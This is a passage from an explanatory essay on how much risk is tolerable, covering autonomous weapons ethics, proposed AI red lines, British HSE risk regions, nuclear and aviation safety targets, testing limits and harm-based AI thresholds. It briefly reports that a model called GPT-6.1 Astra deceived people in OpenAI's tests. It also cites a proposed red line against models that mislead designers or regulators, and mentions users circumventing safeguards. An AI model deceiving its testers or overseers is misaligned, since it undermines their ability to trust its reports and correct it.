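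This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a large gain to one group can outweigh a loss to another. Suppose that a factory gives each nearby villager a one-in-100,000 chance of cancer and earns large profits for shareholders abroad. The total benefit may exceed the total harm, but the villagers have no reason to accept the risk unless they benefit too. Hansson's test can also treat risks of the same size differently. Users of the assistant who run a small risk of getting bad medical advice also get good medical advice. But people who have never used an AI model could die if it helped a terrorist make a pathogen, and its developer would have to show what those people gain in return for the risk.

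The test sets no numerical threshold, and whether a person gains an "advantage" depends on the comparison. A person may be better off with a risky AI system than with no AI, but worse off than with a safer system that the company could have built for a little more money. Hansson's requirement of fairness presumably rules out the comparison with no AI, but somebody still has to judge what is fair. Even so, his answer preserves each person's claim without forbidding nearly everything.

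### Machines that decide to kill

Autonomous weapons are a useful test because some people would reject them even if they reduced the number of deaths. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), such weapons select and strike targets without human intervention, and their users probably won't know who will be hit, or when and where.

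The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, would accept lethal autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, revenge and exhaustion. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It also needn't ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people sometimes do. Arkin thinks this human failing contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that if robots did spare more civilians, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

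Arkin's threshold is a level of risk, set by the soldier's record. He did not think any weapon had reached it. His own laboratory had only a prototype, which it had tested in simulation, and he expected success to come first in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium in the meantime.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, took a different position in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Even if such weapons obeyed the law and saved lives on average, he wrote, people would have to ask whether letting a machine decide whom to kill is inherently wrong. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify using these weapons. Heyns (2017) summarized the disagreement in two questions, "Can they do it?" and "Should they do it?"

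Heyns's objection covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. The laws of war allow a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter, but Heyns thought a human being still has to consider whether each killing is necessary in the circumstances. Programmers cannot do that, because they decide in advance and without the facts. He compared them to a legislature that imposes a mandatory death sentence on everyone who meets certain criteria, leaving the judge no choice. Human Rights Watch makes a related objection based on dignity, that algorithms reduce the people they target to data points.

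The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, also separates the empirical question from the moral one, denying that a weapon is morally superior to a soldier just because it makes fewer mistakes. The laws of war require a person to weigh lives against military aims, and in his view an officer can delegate that duty only to another responsible human. If a machine could tell civilians from fighters better than people can, Asaro would have it advise a soldier who makes the decision.

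That suggestion matters because it reduces the number of additional deaths an absolute limit would cause. Suppose that in comparable operations soldiers wrongly kill 50 civilians and autonomous weapons wrongly kill 30. Banning the weapons seems to result in 20 more deaths. But if soldiers with machine advice wrongly kill 32, the ban results in only two more. How much the advice helps depends on whether the soldier has time to think, and Arkin believes that combat is already becoming too fast for sound human decisions. Nobody knows the real figures, so anyone who supports the ban on principle should be willing to support it even if it results in the larger number of additional deaths.

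One can also question what the principle protects, since a frightened 19-year-old firing at a moving shape does not deliberate much, and an artillery crew may never see the people it kills. The civilians in the area might well prefer the machine. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow says that Arkin's comparison with soldiers relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view of ethics. He also finds the case that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though still strong enough to support a ban.

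Heyns's own position involves a matter of degree. He accepted that human deliberation must occur somewhere in the process leading to an attack, but need not precede every shot. One officer might approve each target, while another approves attacks across a whole district for six hours. An absolute rule has to specify the point between these cases at which human control becomes a formality.

Governments have not yet specified a limit on autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, after a week of UN talks in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision doesn't settle whether any rules will be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).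 The talks operate by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

A draft text discussed in Geneva earlier in the year proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that such weapons comply with the laws of war, ThePrint reported. This is closer to Arkin's reasoning than to Heyns's. If human control is meant to secure compliance, a government could argue that a weapon with an excellent record needs less control. Negotiators who share Heyns's view would have to state that a human decision is required for its own sake.

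### The calls for AI red lines

Several groups have proposed absolute limits for AI more generally. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between researchers from different countries, published five in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose supporters included former heads of state and Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately at the Athens Roundtable, held in London, to discuss possible red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records proposals from the meeting in seven areas, from child safety to nuclear command. These proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

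Some bans restrict how people use an AI system, while bans on its behaviour restrict how developers build it. One behavioural ban in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* requires an AI agent to refuse a homeowner's request to track the neighbours' movements, even if the purpose is security.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, explains that forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours can be enforced differently. A government usually punishes a forbidden use after it happens, as with other crimes. For forbidden behaviours, it can also impose design requirements before anyone uses the system. The paper suggests that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but admits that some of its nine candidates do not meet these criteria. For example, whether advice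 on a weapon of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user already knows, and countries disagree about what counts as discrimination.

Some of the proposed lines are absolute, while others contain a level of risk in a single adverb.

| Proposed line | Source | What it restricts | Absolute, or a level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profiling of people for their political beliefs | The Future Society | Use | Absolute |
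| No AI system able to launch nuclear weapons by itself | The Future Society | Ability | Absolute |
| No attacks on people without meaningful human control | The Future Society | Use | Absolute in form, but "meaningful" is a matter of degree |
| No impersonating a human | World Economic Forum | Behaviour | Absolute in wording |
| No "substantial" help with designing weapons of mass destruction | IDAIS | Behaviour | Level of help |
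| No ability to carry out cyberattacks alone that cause "serious" losses | IDAIS | Ability | Level of harm |
| No ability to mislead designers or regulators "consistently" about the other dangers | IDAIS | Ability | Frequency |

The wording of a limit can determine which models it forbids. GPT-6 Astra, which reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, could presumably cause serious financial losses if someone removed its safeguards. Read literally, the scientists' statement would forbid such a model, because it prohibits the ability to cause such losses. If the scientists meant only that the model must not carry out attacks in practice, good safeguards might be enough.

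The Athens proposal on weapons combines both sides of the argument between Arkin and Heyns. It would ban any weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is proportionate. Arkin would agree with this test, which a better machine could pass. The proposal also calls human confirmation before any lethal attack an "absolute requirement", which would apply however good the machine became. Russell and his co-authors, by contrast, leave open an exception to their red line on physical attacks for regulated military systems that comply with the laws of war.

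Participants at the Athens Roundtable also encountered the philosophers' objection about arbitrary thresholds when they considered limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Some pointed out that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI. Because the change is gradual, any stopping point will look arbitrary to somebody. People can still choose one, as they do with the voting age, but they should explain the range they considered.

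Some bans are absolute in form but exist because of how much harm something causes. In 1988, for example, the American consumer safety regulator banned lawn darts after they had caused a few deaths (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024, *The AI Red Line Challenge*). The objection was to the danger, so it would not apply to a lawn dart that could not pierce skin. The main objection to political profiling, however, would still apply to a more accurate program, and might even be stronger. Asking whether a better product would remove the objection is therefore a fairly good way to tell whether a red line is really about risk.

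Bans on specific behaviours are also hard to guarantee, even when their wording has no adverbs. A police chief can comply fully with a ban on political profiling by never ordering any, but a developer cannot make the same promise about a chatbot, because its answers vary and users keep looking for ways around its safeguards. If people tried a million times in a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and it refused 99.999% of the time, it would still help ten times.

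*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line, and argues that they should redesign the systems if they can't. Taking "never" literally could therefore keep every current chatbot off the market. The essay asks for something slightly weaker, that developers show "with high confidence" that their systems will comply. It compares this to nuclear power, where operators must prove that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low; nuclear regulators have to specify how low that probability must be.

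## How safety-critical engineering decides what risk is too much

A public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell, in Suffolk, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, tell people what level of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this approach to every industry that HSE regulates.

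HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but keep watching it and reduce it where they can. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. A commuter who cycles through heavy traffic tolerates the danger, but still buys a helmet and looks for a quieter route. The same commuter accepts the danger of lightning, which kills about one person in ten million each year, and does little about it.

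### The three regions

HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the top region the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to stop unless somebody can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle region the risk is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the bottom region the risk is broadly acceptable. Inspectors don't usually ask for further precautions there, although the law still requires any that are reasonably practicable.

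| What HSE counts | Boundary, per year | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's chance of being killed | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable, except for fairly unusual groups |
| The chance that an imposed risk kills a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Accidents at one major industrial site that kill 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |
| Anyone's chance of being killed | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable only if ALARP |

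HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly. For example, a rescue crew may briefly accept a risk in the top region to save lives. Most companies never calculate which region their risks fall in, because HSE expects them to follow established good practice first, whatever the estimated risk. A machine with exposed moving parts needs a guard even if it runs for one minute a day.

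The upper limits seldom determine whether a risk is accepted. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and inland fishing died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, so even dangerous industries were well within the limit on average. Outright bans are also rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose vapour is so hard to contain that HSE knew of no reliable way to control it.

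Even a low risk can warrant action. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which put the risk in the bottom region. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, were bearing a risk that the landlords could have removed cheaply.

### Where the numbers came from

HSE based its limit for workers on the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Miners at the coal face, roofers and offshore oil workers had a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work each year, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, and noted that this happened to match the average person's risk of dying in traffic. One in a million was about the chance of being electrocuted at home, a risk that doesn't change how anybody behaves.

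The limit for large accidents was based on a judgment about Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants beside the Thames. HSE studied the danger to people living nearby, the operators made improvements, and after discussion in Parliament ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. In 1992 HSE described that risk as a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. In 2001 it gave the same frequency for an accident with 50 deaths. Casualties can include the injured, so the two descriptions may be closer than they look, but the limit is not a precise measurement of the risk the British public will tolerate.

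All these comparisons show what risks people have tolerated. A miner may have tolerated a 1 in 1,000 risk because the mine was the only employer in the village.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to compare risks and benefits systematically. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity, and compared them with the activities' monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Economists call this method revealed preference, because they use what people do to infer what they want. It works only if people know the risks and have a real choice.

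Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept, a method known as expressed preference. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they surveyed 76 people recruited through a branch of the League of Women Voters in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. The respondents thought that many of these should be much safer, which cast doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable levels of risk. They would tolerate more risk from activities they found useful, and they cared about whether a risk was dreaded or unfamiliar as well as whether it was voluntary. But someone who says in a survey that cars should be ten times safer may still refuse to pay for a safer car, and 76 people from one part of Oregon are a poor sample of people elsewhere.

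HSE invited public comments on its 1988 document, published them all, and then had to defend its figures at another inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point. Michael Barnes, who ran that inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, since their builders could meet it.

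Barnes also suggested limiting the average risk to workers at a plant to 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make that a standard because the average depends on who is counted. A plant could lower its average by including more office staff. Similarly, the average risk from the assistant with 20 million users could fall if ten million more people signed up and hardly ever opened it.

### Gross disproportion

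A company in the middle region has to know when it may stop spending on safety. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), brought after a miner died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Board argued that securing its roads would cost too much for the risk involved, and it lost. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The employer is excused only if it proves that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

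HSE adds in its guidance to inspectors that the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion must be. A company can't use lack of money as an excuse, because its workers are as easily hurt as a rich company's. It also can't choose a much cheaper option that protects people less unless the cost of the safer one would be grossly disproportionate. HSE recognises one exception. If a business could not exist without a particular dangerous design, inspectors may be unable to reject the design and can only ask how to make it safer.

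HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn set of instructions for major chemical sites, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit where the risk was highest. Suppose that a second shut-off valve would cost £500,000 over its life and prevent an expected 0.1 deaths. The benefit is £165,000, so the valve costs about three times what it is worth. The company would have to fit it if the risk were near the top of the tolerable region, but not if the risk were near the bottom, where the ratio falls to about one.

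Lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion must be gross. The law firm Burges Salmon has pointed out that in the Supreme Court case *Quantum v Baker*, Lord Mance called "grossly disproportionate" an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended a plain test of proportionality instead. In March 2026 the UK government chose to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and said it intended to do so by the end of the year.

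### Targets for reactors, aircraft and safety devices

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals set limits relative to the other dangers people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the yearly risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in any other accident. A second goal applies the same percentage to fatal cancers among people within ten miles. In the 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal came to about 1 in 2 million.

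Nobody can measure such a small risk directly, so the Commission's staff also use a substitute goal: serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. A country with about 95 reactors that all just met that goal could expect a damaged core roughly once a century. A plant that misses a goal does not automatically close, because the Commission uses the goals mainly to decide how strict its general rules should be. It must require whatever is necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost, but improvements beyond that must be worth the expense.

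Aviation regulators say that a failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure was derived from earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Engineers then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number chosen as a convenient guess, and divided the allowance among them. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each kind of failure rather than to the whole aircraft.

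A manufacturer must change a design that misses the target before regulators will certify the aircraft type. But the target applies only to failures the manufacturer has recognised as catastrophic. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, which relied on a single sensor, as less than catastrophic. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019.

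Factories assess risk for individual protective functions, such as a switch that stops a tank from overflowing. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for these functions. The level depends on how often a function fails when called on if it is seldom needed, or on its rate of dangerous failures per hour if it works constantly.

| Level | Chance of failing when called on | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
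|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

If a switch falls short of the level the plant needs, the company has to find a better switch, add another layer of protection or change the process.

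### When people misuse the targets

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) argue that the level a plant needs depends on the target it starts from, and that many companies start from the wrong one. For an existing site, they propose that any single accident scenario that would kill ten people should happen less than once in 100,000 years, and any that would kill one person less than once in 10,000 years. The limits they propose for new sites are ten times stricter.

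Suppose that, without a cut-off switch, an overflowing tank would kill ten people about once in 500 years. To meet the target for an existing site, the switch must cut that rate by a factor of 200, which requires level 2. For the same tank, an engineer who mistakenly uses the figure for one death will conclude that level 1 is enough, and one who uses the figures for new sites will choose level 3.

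Some of the mistakes come from confusing the risk to one person with the risk to a group. Stanley and his co-authors describe assessors who divide the limit for an individual by ten because ten people are exposed, although the number of people exposed doesn't change each person's limit. In another of their examples, an accident kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. Each technician faces a higher risk than each operator, even though more operators die, because 30 operators share the shifts and there are only eight technicians. If the accident happens, an operator has a 1 in 5 chance of dying and a technician has a 1 in 2 chance.

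Stanley and colleagues are consultants who sell this kind of assessment, and they rely on their own experience rather than a survey, so it is hard to know how common the errors are. They would keep the targets and require every assessment to state which kind of risk it measures and where its target came from.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* makes a different complaint, that the British nuclear industry treats the lower boundary as a goal. The regulator turned the one-in-a-million risk of death into a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a plant. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year from all sources, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08. Inspectors are supposed to use the 0.02 figure to decide when to stop asking for improvements, but the review found that companies try to reach it at almost any cost. The review calls the result a ratchet.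 In 2006 the regulator lowered some of its dose targets because the industry's doses had fallen, even though estimates of the danger had not changed much.

The UK government agreed that the nuclear sector had become too cautious but kept the three-region framework. It promised that an expert panel would clarify the terms by June 2026. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some of the risk definitions were over 90 days late at the end of September. nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) reported that the nuclear regulator was also revising the principles its inspectors use and expected to publish them in December.

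There is good reason to keep an upper limit even if people sometimes misuse it. HSE points out that comparing costs with benefits alone puts no ceiling on the risk to any one person. Without the numbers, each inspector would still judge what was too dangerous, but companies and neighbours would find that judgement harder to discover and dispute.

### What testing can prove

A target is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. Suppose that a device has worked *n* times without failing. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this record is the one that would give a perfect run only 5% of the time:

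(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when testing has produced no failures. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. A parachute design that has opened 300 times out of 300 may therefore still fail as often as once in a hundred jumps. To show by testing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

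Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but that still requires watching for failures too rare to observe. The other is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours.

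Separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers each wrote a version of one program, and each version ran a million tests. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that showing the versions were independent enough would take as much testing as measuring the software's reliability directly. They showed that testing alone cannot establish that flight software meets its reliability target, which does not mean that the software is unreliable.

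Cars face a milder version of the difficulty, because the target is less strict. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, as they eventually will, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, so such distances are no longer fanciful for a large company, but it covered them on public roads and kept changing the software as it went. (Whether to wait for better cars, which RAND has also studied, is a separate question.)

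### How engineers make up for the missing proof

Engineers can't confirm a one-in-a-billion chance of failure by testing, so they restrict the design. Aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. A designer can check this by going through the components one by one, without knowing exactly how often each breaks.

Engineers also put several protections between a fault and a disaster. HSE notes that a protective system is normally simpler than the thing it protects, because it only has to stop a process, not run it. Simple systems are easier to check. But a single cause can defeat several protections at once. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, the staff removed one safety device after another to carry out a test. British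 reactor designs therefore automate the first half hour after a shutdown to give operators time to think.

HSE's analysts admit that such misunderstandings are too rare for anyone to predict their frequency, but the analysts can still judge which of two designs resists them better. They also judged, without measuring it, that good design could keep such factors from raising the chance of a large release tenfold.

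The industry standard for aircraft software requires stricter development methods as the consequences of failure get worse, but it gives no failure probability. For the most critical programs, it requires tests that exercise every decision in the code. So even aviation, which has a well-known numerical limit on failure probability, uses a procedural rule where nobody can measure the outcome.

All this evidence usually goes into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. An operator might claim that its reactor will shut down if the cooling fails, argue that either of two separate systems could shut it down, and attach the test results for both. Someone who doubts the conclusion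 can then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that both systems use the same power supply.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Engineers call this "paper safety". Making the document longer doesn't prevent it, and the UK government now complains that nuclear safety cases contain too much detail and mostly serve to satisfy regulators.

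### What AI systems lack

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks for frontier models. Feakins and colleagues object that research on such cases concentrates on the moment of release, when a developer argues that its tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is approved on the basis of decisions made throughout its design as well as the tests at the end. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could work in the same way, for instance by changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons. That would help, but an argument from design has less support in AI because developers often can't explain why a change in training changed a model's behaviour, whereas an engine designer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike.

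The usual failures of physical equipment are also well known. A valve can leak, stick open or stick shut, and maintenance records show how often each happens. Nobody has a comparable list for chatbots, which can fail without any part breaking, as GPT-6.1 Astra did when it deceived people in OpenAI's tests. Redundancy is also less dependable for AI, because a second model that checks the first may have learned from much of the same data and share its blind spots. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had shared blind spots too.

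Popular AI systems have the advantage of accumulating experience much faster than aircraft do. If each of the assistant's 20 million users talked to it for an hour a day, it would reach three billion hours in five months. But users would bear the risk while the company gathered its evidence, and the company might never hear of the failures. A man who falls ill after doubling his medicine may not mention the chatbot. The company may also have replaced the model by then. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for significant changes to a certified design, whereas Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 within a few months. A clean record for one version is only weak evidence about the next, since retraining can add new faults as well as remove old ones.

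The most serious difficulty may be that general-purpose systems have no fixed use. The rule of three assumes the trials resemble later use. That assumption is reasonable for a cut-off switch, which does one job in a tank whose contents the engineers know. It is harder to justify for an AI assistant, because people ask it about anything and some deliberately search for requests that get past its safeguards. A billion ordinary conversations about homework are very weak evidence of what will happen when a patient attacker makes a thousand attempts.

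These problems are much smaller for some AI systems. A program that inspects welds in one factory, with fixed cameras and a model that nobody updates, has a stable design and a narrow job. Engineers can list most of the ways it might fail, such as missing a crack, and test it on thousands of welds whose condition they already know. A hospital that used the assistant only to summarise referral letters, and kept the same version for a year, could test it in much the same way.

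## Thresholds stated as harm

A harm-based threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Britain, for example, limits the yearly risk of death for members of the public to 1 in 10,000. This limit is usable because it specifies the harm, the people protected and the period. A company that promised only that its AI assistant would not cause "unacceptable harm" would specify none of these, and its engineers could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

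### What the limit has to specify

Suppose the company behind the assistant with 20 million users wants a limit that an outsider could check. It might write that over any 12 months, the assistant must not raise any user's chance of dying by more than one in a million, compared with that user's chance if they used a search engine instead. To write this limit, the company has to choose the time period, the type of harm, the people covered, the maximum increase in risk and the baseline.

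| Part | The company's choice | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death | Serious injury, lost savings |
| Severity | One death | A single event that kills 50 people |
| Probability | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Period | 12 months | One conversation, the model's whole life |
| Population | Each user | All users together, everyone the assistant affects |
| Baseline | The same person with a search engine | No help at all, a rival assistant |

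Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer risks. American regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A company that allowed a risk of one in a million each for medical advice, household chemicals and self-harm would allow three in a million overall.

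The period matters for the same reason, since one in a million a year is about one in 12 million a month. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year. But building a biological weapon can take several years, so a 12-month period could exclude the harm from a model that gave a terrorist decisive help.

The company also has to decide which harms to attribute to the system. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. That test alone would cover too much, because a popular AI model plays some small part in an enormous number of events. Koessler and colleagues mention the option of counting only direct effects. This would include injuries to users and harm done by criminals with the model's help, but not the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to it.

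### Arguments for and against limits on harm

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for harm-based thresholds is that they limit what people care about. A capability threshold can catch an ability that turns out to be harmless and miss a harmful one. Harm-based thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers. If a company measures both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, it can notice that it is spending millions on the smaller problem. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would show this. But a company can ignore an estimate more easily than a limit it has promised to keep.

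Stating a threshold as harm also gives regulators some flexibility. A rule that required a particular kind of filter might be out of date within a year, whereas a limit on deaths lets developers look for cheaper or better safeguards. But the regulator then has to check whether the developer's estimates are reliable, which takes a lot of expertise.

The strongest objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers don't fully understand why their systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and intelligence agencies, which know how many groups want to build a weapon and how capable those groups are.

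A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it can usually find one. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several assessors so that none could easily steer the total. One would estimate how much the model helps someone plan a biological attack, another how much it helps them obtain materials, and so on. This makes manipulation harder, but someone still chooses the assessors and combines their answers.

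Others object that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, any more than an electricity company can. That is a good reason to state which effects the threshold should cover. They also object that people disagree about what a life is worth and how cautious to be. This problem exists equally without a threshold, because a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on other people's behalf, usually without saying what it is.

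Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define limits on harm, use those limits to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They think harm estimates should, for now, inform both decisions but not determine either.

### Turning a harm limit into something testable

Here is how that might work, with invented numbers. Suppose that ten groups try to carry out a biological attack each year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then

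1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1.0%.

Suppose also that society will accept an increase of at most one percentage point. A model that doubled every group's chance of success would bring the total to about 2.0%, which is roughly the most the limit allows. Testers can't run real attacks, so they set the capability threshold at the point where novices with the model's help complete a harmless version of the difficult laboratory steps twice as often as novices without it.

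*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds safeguards to this calculation. It pairs each measure of danger with a measure of protection, so a model that reaches a given ability must have safeguards of a given strength. A company can work out the required strength from the risk it accepts and the model's ability. In the example, a model that could quadruple each group's chance would add 3 in 1,000 per group instead of 1 in 1,000, so its safeguards would have to keep about two-thirds of the groups from getting that help.

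The answer is only as reliable as the guess about the number of groups. If there are 100, doubling each group's chance raises the yearly risk from about 9.5% to 18.1%, which is far over the limit. Making the estimate at an earlier stage, as Koessler and her co-authors advise, doesn't remove this error, but it lets people argue about the guess before there is a finished model whose expected revenue depends on the answer.

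For dangers whose severity is hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues propose describing a scenario in words and limiting only its probability. They give the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such event in a decade is about 65%. If the limit applied to each of five companies separately, and their risks were independent, the chance in a single year would be about 41%. Campos and colleagues say that the tolerance should cover the total risk society accepts from AI systems, and that regulators should set it through a democratic process. But a company writing its own limit could easily apply it to its own models alone.

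*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends acting on weaker evidence. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a safety margin, set where a model first adds substantially to a danger rather than where the danger becomes severe. For models whose weights anyone can download, it suggests a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw them after release.

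Thresholds stated as harm also require a statistical choice that can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a trial suggests that a model raises the risk of an attack by 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 1.4, and the limit is one point. The model passes if the company compares the limit with the average and fails if it uses the top of the range. The Berkeley group would treat a range that includes the limit as a reason to run a larger trial. That seems right, but the company still needs a rule for what to do with the model in the meantime.

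By September 2026 the field had not settled on a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compared two approaches. One breaks an attack into steps and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can represent defenders as well as attackers, but its standard form can't represent a loop in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

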